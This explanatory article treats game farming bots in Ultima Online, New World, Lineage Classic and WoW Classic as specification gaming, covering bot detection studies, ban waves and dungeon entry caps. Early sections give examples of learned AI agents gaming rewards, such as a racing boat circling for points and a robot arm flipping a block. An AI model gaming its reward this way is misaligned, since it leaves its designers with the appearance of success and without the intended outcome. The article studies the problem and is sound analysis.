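# Game bots that exploit scoring and resource loopholes as cases of specification gaming

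## Farming bots, scores and specification gaming

Online role-playing games such as World of Warcraft put thousands of players into one shared world, which keeps running when any of them logs off. Killing a monster or finishing a quest earns a player experience points, which raise the character's level, and often currency, usually gold. Monsters also occasionally leave behind items, called "drops", and the best ones are rare. Many online shooters have a simpler reward system, with experience points and items for time spent in matches.

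A farming bot is a program that plays a live game unattended to collect currency, items or experience points, usually by following a script a person wrote. Programs that learn to play for points can behave similarly. In the racing game CoastRunners, a boat controlled by such a program circled through targets instead of finishing the race. Artificial intelligence researchers call this specification gaming, which means behaviour that satisfies the literal objective or rules without achieving the outcome the designer intended.

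### What the payments stand for

A sword in an online game is a database entry that would cost the company almost nothing to copy, but companies deliberately keep it scarce. The World Bank's *Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy*, a 2011 study of paid work in and around online services, describes how designers create artificial obstacles so that an item takes effort to get and is meaningful to own. Other players can then treat a character's equipment as evidence of what its owner has achieved.

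Designers refine many games over years so that the scoring and feedback guide people as they pick up skills, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people working on them.

Gold and experience points are therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the engaged play the designer wants. Engaged players explore, get better at fighting, join a group and come back next week. A server can't measure engagement directly, but it can count dead monsters. For human players, kills and engagement mostly go together, because a person can hardly kill three hundred monsters without playing the game.

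Game designers have long known that players will pursue rewards in ways the designers didn't intend. The game designer Raph Koster (2003), in *Austin Game Conference 2003 Keynote Theory of Fun*, warned that players who spot an optimal path will take it instead of the "intended gameplay", and will make the game as predictable as they can, which makes it boring. *Water Finds a Crack* (2011), a Game Developer column by the Civilization designer Soren Johnson, gives an example from Morrowind, a role-playing game that raised a skill whenever a player used it. People ran into walls for hours to train Athletics and jumped on the spot to train Acrobatics, even though they disliked doing it. Boredom puts some limit on how far a person will pursue a badly designed reward, but it doesn't limit a program.

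### How game items came to be worth money

People automate gold collection on a large scale mainly because they can sell the gold for real money to players who have more money than time. According to the World Bank study, this trade began in small online games of the 1980s and spread to Ultima Online, EverQuest and Lineage in the late 1990s. The designers of those games had meant the currency to work like Monopoly money, but around 1999 players began to auction their in-game possessions on eBay. Buyers paid by cheque or money order, then met the seller inside the game to collect what they had bought. In 2007 a World of Warcraft character sold for about $9,500.

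The study estimated the size of the market by multiplying the number of paying players by the share who buy from other players or outside sellers, and then by what those buyers spend in a year. This gave $3.0 billion for 2009, roughly a quarter of what the online game industry earned. The total appears to contain an error. For Europe, North America and Japan, the study lists 30 million players, of whom 22% buy, at $369 a year each. This comes to about $2.4 billion, but the table has $578 million, which matches the $87.50 a year that the study assumes for developing countries. With the listed figure, the world total would be nearer $4.9 billion. The inputs are rough survey numbers, but on either total, producing gold in bulk was lucrative.

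One industry expert in the study guessed that bot farms made half of the currency that retailers sold, human workers made 30%, and thieves stole the remaining 20% from other people's accounts. A bot farm needed perhaps a tenth as many staff as a manual one.

The operator is the person or business that runs farming bots and profits from what they collect. Most game companies forbid the trade in their terms of service and close the accounts they catch, sometimes many at once in a ban wave. According to the World Bank study, producers treated new accounts as a normal business cost. In October 2026, Williams and Whitelock reported in *Engaging in RMT is not worth putting your account at risk* that Blizzard, the company behind World of Warcraft, was still working against bots and real-money trading ("RMT") in its new game World of Warcraft: Forever, and that penalties for gold buyers could include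 permanent bans.

### Scripts, learned agents and language-model agents

A typical farming bot does not learn. A person scripts where it goes and what it attacks, and the bot repeats the script until it breaks or the game company closes the account. If the bot exploits a weakness in the game, a person found that weakness beforehand.

A learned agent is a program whose behaviour comes from training on a reward rather than from hand-written rules. The usual method is reinforcement learning. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, and receives a number, the reward, as it goes along. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens in the environment into that number. At first the agent acts more or less at random. Over thousands or millions of attempts, the training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Training favours a high total reward over the long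 run, so an agent can learn to give up some reward now for more later. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. The designer has reasons for wanting the mug in the sink, but training uses only the reward.

A language-model agent is a large language model that completes a task in steps, by writing code or issuing commands. The model first learns from vast amounts of internet text, and its developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning on skills such as mathematics and programming. It may never have trained on the game it is playing. Someone describes the task to it in words and may score the result. Because the agent can write code, it can write a farming script, which is then both a scripted bot and a product of machine learning.

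### Specification gaming, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the standard definition of the term: behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting and placing the block is hard, so the agent collected the reward by flipping it upside down, which put the bottom face on top.

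Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, which worked correctly. If the only question is whether an algorithm can find high rewards, the flipped block is even a good sign. They also warn that a strong algorithm may find an intricate way around a slightly wrong specification, while a weaker one would miss it and stay closer to what the designer intended.

The definition doesn't require machine learning. Krakovna and colleagues mention a student who copies a classmate's homework. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing litter to its handler. The dolphin stored the litter in a corner and tore off small pieces, trading each one for a fish. A farming bot also fits the definition if the game's payout rules count as the specification.

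Many authors, including Dharna and colleagues, use "reward hacking" as a synonym for specification gaming. A narrower sense is more useful when discussing scripts and learned agents together. In this sense, reward hacking is specification gaming by an AI agent that is trained on a reward or scored by one, which is also the setting of the term's formal definitions. An ordinary farming bot can game a specification, but it has no reward function to hack.

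Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification that are easily confused. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the proxy the designer wrote down, and the revealed specification is what the system actually does. They were writing about machine learning, but online games have the same three levels. A designer who wants players to have an adventure might write a rule that awards four gold per wolf, and the result may be a character that kills wolves around the clock.

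The general case is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Dharna and colleagues give its common form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The World Bank study describes this happening to game items, without using the name. A rare sword once showed other players that its owner had done something difficult, but it showed less once anyone could buy it for dollars. The study adds that this complaint lost some of its force when game companies began to sell currency and items themselves.

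### Flawed scores, flawed environments and bugs

A loophole is any gap between what the rules reward and what the designer meant to reward. Dharna and colleagues sort their accounts of reward hacking by whether the loophole is in the scoring or in the game's software.

In some cases the score is flawed, so an agent can use the game's intended mechanics to collect points for something the designer did not care about. For example, a fishing game might give one point for each fish landed, as a proxy for filling the village larder. An agent could score by repeatedly catching the same carp and throwing it back, which is ordinary fishing but leaves the larder empty.

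In other cases, the environment is flawed. The score may be sensible, but the software permits something nobody foresaw. For example, a racing game might reward the fastest time to the finish line but have a small hole in the barrier beside the start. An agent that slips through the hole could reach the line in four seconds.

The remedies differ too. The fishing game needs a new scoring rule, while the racing game needs its barrier repaired. Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary between the two cases is unclear, since rewards and environment together make up the task, and a designer could also address the hole in the barrier by penalizing drivers who go through it. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" for both. In their view, a simulator bug matters mainly as a false assumption about how the world works, and designers make many such assumptions outside simulators too.

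Game companies make a related distinction between bugs and intended mechanics used at an unintended scale. Civilization 3, a strategy game discussed in Johnson's column, let players cut down a forest for ten units of production and later replant it. The designers intended both rules, but they hadn't planned for players who covered an empire with workers endlessly planting and felling the same trees.

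Farming bots are often cases of specification gaming. Suppose a designer decides how much gold a monster drops based on someone who plays two hours a day. A program that never logs off collects twelve times as much, and an operator with fifty such accounts collects six hundred times as much, although each kill is legitimate. This kind of loophole is hard to close because ordinary players use and like the rule that creates it. Sometimes a designer can add a penalty that grows with scale. In earlier Civilization games, a swarm of tiny cities beat a few large ones. Civilization 4 added a maintenance cost per city that rose with the number of cities, so the swarm was no longer worthwhile.

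A bug is a mistake in the software or its data, and a case from November 2026, involving human players and no bots, suggests that bugs can be hard to identify. In World of Warcraft: Forever, a group of ordinary enemies in the dungeon Blackmaw Hold dropped the loot of much tougher "elite" ones. Output Lag's *WoW* (2026) quotes Blizzard's ruling that players who had run the dungeon a few times and come out richer had done nothing wrong. But a couple of hundred had recognised the error and spent long hours farming only those enemies, and Blizzard set about removing their gold and suspending the worst offenders. One streamer who had farmed the dungeon argued that it was an overpowered spot and not a bug, since comparable enemies elsewhere had the same drops.

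Blizzard had no objection to efficiency itself. "Finding efficient farming spots has always been part of the game", the company wrote, as quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Blizzard swings ban hammer at World of Warcraft*. The ruling depended on what the designers had intended and what the players knew. The server could not detect either, and it rewarded the casual visitors and the farmers by the same rule. Outsiders can also mistake an intended feature for a bug. Johnson notes that the developers of Super Mario Bros. deliberately included the famous trick for endless free lives, even though it looks like a bug.

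In South Korea, whether game goods can legally be sold depends on how the seller got them. The World Bank study describes a 2007 amendment that bans the sale of goods obtained by exploiting security holes or running bots, but not of goods from normal play. In 2009 the country's Supreme Court acquitted two dealers in game currency because nobody had shown that their stock came from anything but normal play.

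### Designer, operator and program

Whether a farming bot has gone wrong depends on whose aims one has in mind. The game's designer wants engaged play and gets a character that nobody is watching. The operator wants gold to sell and gets it. The program, if it is a script, has no aims at all and does what its author wrote. So the same behaviour is a failure of the designer's specification and a success of the operator's. (The people who buy the gold are a further party, and they are usually content as well.)

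Rudner and Toner compare specification problems to what economists call principal–agent problems, in which one person delegates a task to another whose understanding or incentives differ. The comparison fits a learned agent fairly well but is a poor fit for a gold farm operator, because the game company never delegated a task to the operator. The operator understands what the designer wanted but has a different goal.

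In a laboratory, the research team takes the operator's role, choosing the reward function and running the program. But the team rarely benefits from a loophole, because it wanted an agent that plays well, not just one that scores well. The game's designer is often a third party who wrote the scoring years earlier to keep human players interested and had no reason to consider how a program trained on it would behave.

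## Gold-farming bots in Ultima Online, New World and Lineage

Few bot operators describe their business in public, but Richard Thurman, an American programmer, did so after closing his. In 2002 and 2003 he built up a fleet of gold-farming bots in Ultima Online, a fantasy role-playing game from Electronic Arts. IEEE Spectrum's *Playing Dirty* gives his account.

### Thurman's fleet in Ultima Online

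Thurman had played Ultima Online since 1997 and knew that people paid dollars for its gold, but he couldn't collect it fast enough by hand to earn much. He spent three months writing about 50,000 lines of code that played the game for him, then installed the program on 30 cheap computers, each with its own account and character. At his peak he earned more than $25,000 a month, and he quit his job as a software consultant.

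The program couldn't identify profitable trades, so Thurman looked for them himself and quickly wrote code for each one he found. In one, a character bought raw birds from a butcher, cooked them and sold them to tavern keepers at a profit. Players normally cooked one bird at a time, but Thurman's fleet cooked as many as 500 at once and earned in minutes what would have taken one player weeks. He also had his characters mine ore, melt it into ingots and exchange those for gold.

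The cooking trade seems to have had two loopholes. The first was in the payout rule, since the taverns kept paying for birds well beyond any plausible demand. This flaw was harmless as long as a person had to cook each bird. The second was in the software. Five hundred birds across 30 computers is about 17 each, so the limit of one at a time evidently didn't apply to Thurman's program.

IEEE Spectrum also gives a top rate of $2,400 an hour, or $80 for each of the 30 characters. This can't have been typical, since at that rate the fleet would have made $25,000 in under eleven hours. Both figures appear to be Thurman's own.

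Electronic Arts targeted bot operators' accounts, which it could ban in bulk. Its game masters (employees or volunteers who patrol the world as characters) looked for suspicious activity. They also walked up to characters and asked questions that only someone looking at the screen could answer, such as the colour of the game master's shirt. Thurman passed a few of these checks and describes them as close calls. The article mentions no change to the rules for cooking or mining. Such a change might not have hurt him much, because he could write code for a new trade as soon as he noticed one.

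Much of Thurman's competition was human. Patrick Bernard, who worked for a gold-farming team, told the magazine that he could bring in $1,000 of gold an hour, for which he received $15. Hired players could also do things that Thurman's characters couldn't, such as ganging up on giant monsters that carried large rewards. "They're not cooking birds," Thurman said, with some envy. The game companies were ambivalent about the trade. Sony said it had expelled more than 20,000 suspected gold farmers from its online games, but it also ran an official exchange for virtual items and took a cut of players' trades.

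Thurman shut down his business in December 2003 because a rival gold farmer had begun threatening him and his family. He then took a programming job.

### Gathering bots in New World

Thurman sold his birds to shopkeepers run by the game, so few other players would have noticed the trade. In New World, a role-playing game that Amazon launched on 28 September 2021, bots competed with other players for raw materials and then sold the materials to them. A script that walks a character in circles can gather the game's herbs, ore, fish and leather, which players make into equipment or sell to each other at a trading post.

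Players began complaining about bots within three weeks of New World's launch. Dexerto (2021) collected several complaints from the game's Reddit forum. One group of players had fenced in a level 30 character that ran the same route over and over. Another player described a character that had reached level 32 only by picking hemp. A third had watched a level 3 character collect water since launch day, and thought a person had initially controlled it because it used to respond when others danced in front of it. Sellers on eBay were asking about $200 for 20,000 coins.

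By the end of November, New World players were reporting botting on a larger scale. According to Kotaku (2021), bots had occupied some of the best fishing spots for weeks, and others were collecting leather and azoth water, a crafting material. Players posted pictures of clusters of bots and complained that the prices of materials were collapsing.

Dexerto wrote that the bots were inflating prices, while Kotaku wrote that they were driving prices down. Kotaku's account is more plausible for the materials the bots sold. A bot that sells hemp adds to the supply and receives coin that another player already had, so hemp gets cheaper while the total amount of money stays the same. General inflation would require new coin, which enters the game through quest rewards and similar payouts. But neither outlet published any prices, and both relied on players' posts.

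Other factors also affected New World's market. Players can take up every kind of gathering at once, which many similar games don't allow, and GeekWire's *Amazon's New World online game bans nearly 8,000 accounts for botting* notes that this was already pushing prices down before bots lowered them further. Players had also found a way to duplicate items and coins. In response, Amazon temporarily shut down the whole in-game economy and permanently banned more than 1,200 people. The number of simultaneous players had also fallen, from a peak of over 913,000 to between 130,000 and 140,000 in early December.

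Amazon had the data to separate these causes but published no such analysis. Rock Paper Shotgun's *New World turns wealth and character transfers back on* quotes the company as saying in early November, before the worst of the complaints, that the economy was "performing within acceptable levels". Players clearly lost fishing spots to bots, but it is unknown how much of the fall in prices was due to bots.

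Coin sellers in New World (2021) were creating new characters and transferring the money they earned to other accounts, according to Amazon's patch notes of 3 November. As part of its first response, Amazon moved some of the coin from early quests to later ones in the main story and kept the total the same, so characters abandoned after an hour earned less without any loss to players who finished the story. The patch also barred characters below level 10, and accounts less than 72 hours old, from trading directly with other players or sending them currency, and it required new characters to accept an introductory quest before using the trading post. Amazon turned off Steam's family sharing, which lets several accounts play one purchased copy, because of "bots, gold sellers, and ban evaders", according to Wccftech's *New World Devs Address Economy Changes, Add Measures to Fight Coin Sellers*.

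These rules use level and account age as proxies for being a genuine player. They probably worked better against coin sellers' throwaway characters than against gathering bots. New World awards experience for gathering, so the hemp picker had long since passed level 10 just by picking hemp. The bots in Kotaku's report, published almost four weeks after the patch, were high-level.

Amazon then turned to bans, closing more than 7,700 accounts in a single day. Kotaku's report places this on 29 November, and GeekWire's on 1 December. Before that, some players had dealt with bots themselves. The scripts were so simple that an obstacle in the path or a provoked fight could disrupt them.

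### Bots in server logs

Players recognise a bot by watching it for a while. The company that runs the server records every kill, trade and message, and researchers have used such logs to find out how bots differ from people.

In *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics* (2016), Kang, Jeong and colleagues worked with NCSoft, the South Korean company behind the Lineage games, to study logs from Aion, another of its role-playing games. The data cover 88 days in 2010 and 49,739 characters that had played for more than three hours. NCSoft had banned 7,702 of these as bots, with staff checking each case, and the researchers treated the ban list as correct.

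The most obvious sign of a bot was repetition. A person can hardly harvest more than 1,000 items in a day, but 60% of the bots harvested more than 5,000. Bots could also play for 24 hours without a break, while most human players were absent during working hours.

The bots also did fewer kinds of things. Gaining experience, picking up items and earning money made up about half of their logged actions, compared with a third for human players. But the share of actions that earned points for defeating other players was three times as high among humans. Those points raise a character's rank, which matters much more to a person who wants to be admired than to an operator who sells gold. So the bots concentrated on the rewards that their operators could resell.

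Kang and colleagues measured how varied a character's social interactions were by counting seven kinds: parties (temporary groups), friendships, trades, private messages, mail, shops and guilds (standing groups). They then calculated the Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a character's interactions that are of kind i. The entropy is 0 for a character that only trades, ln 2 (about 0.69) for one that divides its interactions equally between two kinds, and about 1.95 for one that divides them equally among all seven. Human players averaged 0.84 and bots 0.43.

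Bots joined parties, but they stayed in them longer than humans did and with the same few partners. The average party lasted more than 4 hours and 10 minutes for 80% of the bots, compared with less than 2 hours and 20 minutes for 80% of the humans, which is roughly the time a group needs for a difficult mission. Human players had about 18 times as many party partners as bots did.

Goods often moved in one direction. During the 88 days, five characters received items by mail from many other bots more than 6,000 times. Kang and colleagues infer that the five were collectors for organised groups, in which some bots farm and others gather the proceeds for sale. The New World coin sellers worked in much the same way, moving money from new characters to other accounts.

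To build a detector, the researchers started with 114 features of this kind and kept the 62 that were most informative about whether a character was on the ban list. Of the four standard algorithms they trained on these features, the best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It classified 96.1% of characters correctly in tenfold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data is used once to test a model trained on the other nine tenths.

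An accuracy of 96.1% is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that called every character human would be right 84.5% of the time. The recall, or share of banned bots that the detector found, was 74.2%. Over the whole dataset this means about 2,000 missed bots. The precision, or share of flagged characters that really were on the list, was 95.6%, which leaves some 260 mistaken flags. (Together these would put the accuracy at about 95.5%, so the published figures don't quite fit each other.)

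All of these numbers measure agreement with NCSoft's ban list, which is a proxy for being a bot. A bot that the company never caught counts as a human in the data, so the study counts flagging it as an error and missing it as a success. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the list is incomplete. NCSoft blocked accounts that collected enough penalty points for abnormal activity, and some bots avoided this. When the researchers went through the supposed false alarms week by week, they found harvesting bots and party-playing bots among them.

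The true precision may therefore have been higher than 95.6%, and the true recall may have been lower, since nobody knows how many bots escaped both the company and the detector. If NCSoft's penalty points depended on long hours and huge harvests, a model trained on the resulting bans would mostly learn to detect those same traits, and a bot that played shorter hours and harvested less would evade both the penalty system and the model.

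Son and Kim (2025), both at NCSoft, detect bots without labels in *Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs* (massively multiplayer online role-playing games). Their method uses only the number of minutes a character took to reach each level up to 50. Bots that follow the same optimised route visit the same hunting grounds and complete the same quests, so their times are nearly identical, while human players' times vary more.

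A neural network turns each character's list of times into a point, placing similar lists close together. A clustering algorithm then picks out groups of at least three neighbouring points, because three is the smallest bot group that NCSoft usually sees. The language model GPT-4o compares the times within each group and removes any character that seems to be played by a person. A human moderator, who can see the times plotted as curves, makes the final decision. Son and Kim wanted a method that moderators could explain, because wrongful bans can lead to legal disputes.

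The researchers trained the network on about a million records from three mobile games, collected in the last three months of 2024, and evaluated the method on 38,514 records from the following two weeks. The data had no labels, so they could not calculate accuracy. They checked whether the characters in a group also had similar login patterns, which would suggest that one operator controlled them. The best possible score on this check is 1. The language model's review improved the score in all three games, for example from 2.66 to 1.80 in the first, and shortened the daily list of suspects by between 34% and 46%.

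This is reasonable evidence that the remaining characters belong together, but weaker evidence that they are bots, since friends who play together every evening might also level up and log in at the same times. The method also can't find a bot that works alone, or show how many bots it missed.

### Lineage Classic in 2026

In February 2026 NCSoft released Lineage Classic, a recreation of the early-2000s version of Lineage, in South Korea and Taiwan. The Korean journalist 문 (2026), in *알고 보니 '영크크' 게임"…20대 몰린 '리니지 클래식', 시즌2 예고*, reports 1.53 million monthly users and a peak of 490,000 people playing at once. Players hunt almost entirely by hand, clicking on monsters one by one. Bot farms, which Korean players call "workshops", arrived within weeks of the release.

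Inven Global's *Under Siege by Bot Farms* describes hunting grounds full of characters with the same short name, numbered 1 to 40. Spaces that should have held ten characters held 20 to 50. On the most crowded servers, weekend login queues took more than ten hours to clear.

According to the article, the farms also make progress harder for everyone else. Bots that hunt around the clock bring in large amounts of items and of Adena, the game's currency. The items lose value until they sell for barely more than the game's own shops pay for them. This soon affects human players, who sell what they find to buy the potions they need to keep hunting. Adena also becomes cheaper in real money. The scrolls that strengthen weapons and armour cost a roughly fixed amount of Adena in the shops, so they become cheaper too, but only for people who break the rules by buying Adena for cash, and everyone else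 falls behind. Inven Global gives no price data, so this is an informed description and not a measurement.

Inven Global's *'Mul-ori' (Water Duck) Go Away! Lineage Classic Imposes Character Creation Limits* reports that in April, operators competed to farm more Adena as it lost value. They also stopped trying to hide, and one series of characters, all named Mul-ori, was numbered past 100.

NCSoft at first relied mainly on ban waves. By late February it had restricted more than 1.38 million accounts in 15 rounds. It also began a "Clean Campaign", which rewarded players for reporting bots and stationed computer-controlled guards in the hunting grounds to pursue suspicious characters. By 19 March it had taken measures against about 3.62 million accounts, according to Lee, a reporter for the Korean news site Digital Today. The measures included sanctions, verification steps and an in-game jail.

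That total is more than twice the game's number of monthly users. Even if NCSoft acted against some accounts more than once, operators must have been opening huge numbers of new ones. Totals like this are a poor measure of success, because a rising count could mean either better detection or more bots.

Operators returned easily because they used stolen identities, so in April NCSoft tried to make new accounts harder to obtain. It blocked new characters on ten servers. On 16 April it announced another 150,000 permanent bans and began to introduce real-name checks, according to Inven Global's *Phased Introduction of Real-Name Authentication! Lineage Classic Strengthens Response to Abnormal Gameplay*. Login queues that had reached the thousands shrank rapidly on the major servers. But this was not enough, and on 29 April the company blocked new characters on 27 servers, which also shut out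 genuine newcomers. A week later it allowed new characters again on all but six of them.

Some players took action against the bots, and videos of their efforts drew hundreds of thousands of views. Fighting the bots directly was risky because the game turns characters' names red if they attack other players beyond a certain point. Lee describes players sending their pets to attack instead, or blocking narrow passages on the bots' routes.

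South Korean law offers limited help. It punishes people who make or distribute illegal game programs with up to a year in prison or a fine of 10 million won, but has no separate provision for people who use them. Lee notes that distributors can earn many times the maximum fine. NCSoft has tried to get around the gap for its newer game Aion 2 by filing criminal complaints against about ten users for obstruction of business. A bill before the National Assembly would punish habitual users who seriously disrupt play for others. Critics call the bill excessive and point out that most of the farms operate from abroad.

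The bans therefore continue. The Korean reporter 박 (2026) writes in *게임 흥행에 몰려드는 '작업장'···게임업계, 수만개 계정 무더기 제재* that NCSoft restricted accounts more than 75,000 times in October 2026 in Aion 2's global service alone.

NCSoft allows some automation in Lineage Classic. In a zone called the Corrupted Land, players may let their characters hunt automatically for three hours a day. The zone was so crowded that the company opened more of it on 6 May, as Inven Global's *Death Knight Arrives! Expanded Hunting Grounds with the 'Corrupted Land' Update* reports. Unattended hunting anywhere else in the game is grounds for a ban. The daily allowance limits what each character can collect in the zone, much as a cap on dungeon entries does in World of Warcraft Classic, but an operator who can keep adding characters can still collect more.

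## Dungeon-farming bots and the entry cap in World of Warcraft Classic

World of Warcraft Classic, which Blizzard launched in 2019, recreates World of Warcraft roughly as it was in 2006. Gold is much scarcer than in the modern game, and players steadily need it for potions and equipment, so gold sellers have plenty of customers. In 2020 many of their bots farmed dungeons, and Blizzard responded by limiting how often any player could enter one.

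### The dungeon loop

A dungeon in World of Warcraft is an instance, a private copy that the server creates for one group of players. Five friends who enter the dungeon Stratholme meet no other groups, and all of its enemies are alive when they arrive. Guild Wars 2, a rival role-playing game, also makes its dungeons private because they are balanced to challenge a small group, according to the Guild Wars 2 Wiki.

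Outdoors, dead enemies take time to reappear and everyone nearby competes for them, so a second bot in the same field earns less than the first. In a dungeon, each group gets its own copy, and when the group leaves and resets it, the server makes a new one with the enemies and their loot back in place. Fifty bots can therefore farm Stratholme at once without competing with each other, and each can start again as soon as it finishes.

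The bots repeatedly entered a dungeon, killed the enemies they could manage, picked up whatever dropped, then left and reset the dungeon. From time to time they sold the items to the game's shopkeepers or to other players, and their operators sold the gold for real money. Mein-MMO's *Blizzard finally comments on bots in WoW Classic, disappoints players* describes how some bots also earned gold by "boosting", in which a strong character leads weaker ones through a dungeon for a fee.

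Entering a dungeon, fighting, looting, resetting it and selling the loot are all intended mechanics. The best items drop rarely, so designers expect people to run a dungeon more than once. Many human players ran the same loop, and one forum user estimated that a mage could earn 50 to 100 gold an hour killing plant monsters in the dungeon Dire Maul. Blizzard's rules forbade automating the loop and selling the proceeds for real money. The payout rule did not account for a character that could repeat the loop all day, much as the scoring in CoastRunners did not account for a boat that kept circling.

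A private copy of a dungeon also hides a bot from players who might report it, but they could still use a search command to list the characters inside. One player who searched Stratholme in June 2020 counted 15 mages, five druids and five priests.

### The cap of June 2020

Blizzard's *New Instance Limit in WoW Classic* announced that players could enter at most 30 dungeons and raids (dungeons for larger groups) per day on each realm (a separate copy of the game world). An existing rule limited them to five per hour. Both limits applied to the combined entries of all of an account's characters on the realm, and every reset counted as a new entry. Battlegrounds, where players fight each other, were exempt.

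In the same month, Blizzard's *Actions Taken to Address Exploitative Gameplay* reported that the company had closed or suspended over 74,000 World of Warcraft accounts in the Americas, Oceania and Europe within a month. Most had used automation, typically to gather resources or kill enemies. But Blizzard called its bans "simply a cost of doing business" for the organisations behind the bots.

Bans were also slow, because Blizzard had to confirm that nobody was at the keyboard. If its software found no known cheat and nothing unusual in the measurements, staff had to gather evidence by hand. Mistakes were a concern. After a ban wave in May, many players had complained that they were innocent, and Mein-MMO's *Wave of bans in WoW* (2020) described a good number of them as probably innocent. A cap applies to every account, so it requires no such judgement.

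Before the daily cap, a bot running all day at the limit of five entries per hour could make 120 entries. The cap cut this by 75%, to 30, which the bot would reach after six hours.

The daily cap of 30 entries had the largest effect on bots running at the hourly limit, where a run takes 12 minutes on average. A bot that needed 24 minutes per run could make only 60 entries a day without the cap, so the cap halved its total. One that needed 48 minutes lost nothing, because 30 such runs fill the whole day. The cap therefore gave operators a reason to clear more of a dungeon on each visit. A bot running at the hourly limit used up its entries in six hours and could still farm outdoors for the other 18.

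Blizzard's *WoW Classic Hotfixes* (2020), a note from 8 July, explains that both limits were meant to reduce the profits of new bots before the company removed them. A simple formula shows how this could work. An operator's profit on one bot is

profit = d × n × g − c

where d is the number of days before Blizzard closes the account, n is the number of dungeon entries per day, g is the value of the gold from one entry, and c is the cost of buying the account and preparing a character. Bans lower d, and the cap lowers n.

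Suppose a bot costs as much to prepare as it earns from 600 dungeon entries. The operator breaks even after five days at 120 entries a day without the cap, or after twenty days at 30 a day with it. If Blizzard closes the account on day ten, the bot has earned twice its cost without the cap but only half its cost with it. A cap can therefore make a botting business unprofitable even if bans get no faster. Blizzard has never published the real figures, so nobody outside the company can say how often this happened.

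The ban figures give little sign that operators gave up. Furious, a pseudonymous writer for the fan site Warcraft Tavern, relayed Blizzard's next count in *40 thousand more accounts penalized for botting since June 17th*. Blizzard was now acting against 2,000 to 3,000 accounts on a typical day, compared with an average of about 2,400 a day in the earlier count of 74,000 in a month. The two counts cover slightly different regions, and ban totals are as ambiguous here as in Lineage Classic, but new bots were evidently arriving about as fast as Blizzard removed them.

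Some players found Stratholme nearly empty after the June bans, and one noticed that the price of Righteous Orbs, a crafting material, was recovering. Others still saw suspicious groups there.

### What the cap cost honest players

Many players objected that the cap affected them as well. The forum post *These new changes seriously harm active players* says the cap "does not distinguish between very active players, and bots". Some streamers sold boosts for more than six hours a day, and players who set levelling records went through well over 100 instances in a day. The poster also expected to turn down guild members who asked for help in a dungeon, because each run would use up an entry.

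The cap was a particular problem for players who made short visits. Some wanted an item from Jed, an enemy who appears in only some copies of one dungeon, so they went in, checked for him, and reset the dungeon if he wasn't there. One of them said a failed check took five seconds but used as much of the allowance as an hour-long run. Another player worried that taking a second character through dungeons could keep the first one out of that evening's raid.

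Other players thought the complaints were exaggerated. A typical dungeon run with a full group takes about an hour, so 30 in a day is impossible, and one dedicated solo farmer had never managed more than 15. But in the replies to Blizzard's announcement, one player told the company to ban the bots and called the cap a "band aid". That comment got 207 likes, more than the announcement itself.

In July, Blizzard relaxed the rule by counting entries separately for each character, which it said would be "just as effective" and less restrictive for people with several characters. An account with four characters capable of farming could then make 120 entries a day again, 30 with each character. The cap still slowed down new bots, Blizzard's stated target, because preparing four characters takes longer than preparing one, but it did much less against established bots.

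Blizzard gave its fullest answer to the objection almost a year later, in a statement reproduced in Warcraft Tavern's *Daily Per-Character Dungeon Limit Update* (2021). It said it had chosen the limit after finding from measurements that it would affect "an extremely low number of legitimate accounts". This is plausible and consistent with the complaints, because a rule that affects very few people can still be a heavy burden on them. Blizzard gave no figure, and a count of accounts that would have exceeded 30 entries would miss players who stopped at 25 to save entries for a raid, or who no longer helped their friends.

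### What changed in May 2021

The statement announced the end of the daily cap, but only for Burning Crusade Classic, a recreation of the game's first expansion that Blizzard was about to release. Players could move to it or stay with the original game on "Classic Era" realms. Blizzard removed the daily cap from the Burning Crusade realms when the preparatory patch arrived, but kept the limit of five an hour on both versions.

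Blizzard did this because the expansion was about to change how legitimate players behaved. It added two playable races, and the company expected many people to start new characters and take them through dungeons quickly. A cap of 30 had worked because few humans came near it, but Blizzard could no longer predict how many would. It promised to reconsider after the rush.

Accounts of the limits differ, partly because they describe different versions and dates. Blizzard's support text in May 2021, quoted by a player in the forum thread *Instance Cap*, still limited each character to 30 instances a day in both versions and exempted 40-player raids. The player believed the cap still counted all of a player's characters on a realm together, although Blizzard had changed this ten months earlier. After the patch, players in the thread *Instance lockouts are now account wide* reported that their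 characters again shared the hourly limit.

| Date | Version | Entries per hour | Entries per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2005 | Original World of Warcraft | 5 per realm | No cap |
| June 2020 | World of Warcraft Classic | 5 per realm | 30 per realm |
| July 2020 | World of Warcraft Classic | 5 per character | 30 per character |
| May 2021 | Burning Crusade Classic | 5 | No cap |
| May 2021 | Classic Era | 5 | 30, apparently unchanged |

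The daily cap seems to have disappeared from newer Classic realms too. Blizzard's *You Have Entered Too Many Instances Recently*, a later support page, lists a limit of ten entries an hour for Classic and no daily maximum. On the Anniversary realms, where players have been starting afresh since late 2024, a player in *Classic Anniversary Realm (Nightslayer) Daily Dungeon Cap* reported 76 dungeons and two raids within 24 hours. The hourly limit is less certain, because *Classic Wow Instance Lockout Cap* reports the error message after only five entries, spread over two characters.

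### Diminishing returns in Guild Wars 2

ArenaNet, the studio behind the Guild Wars games, has mostly tried to make repetition less profitable instead of forbidding it. In the first Guild Wars, it at first fought bots by making monsters smarter, so that they scattered or ran away, and by penalising players who repeatedly farmed the same monsters. These measures made the game less fun for everyone else.

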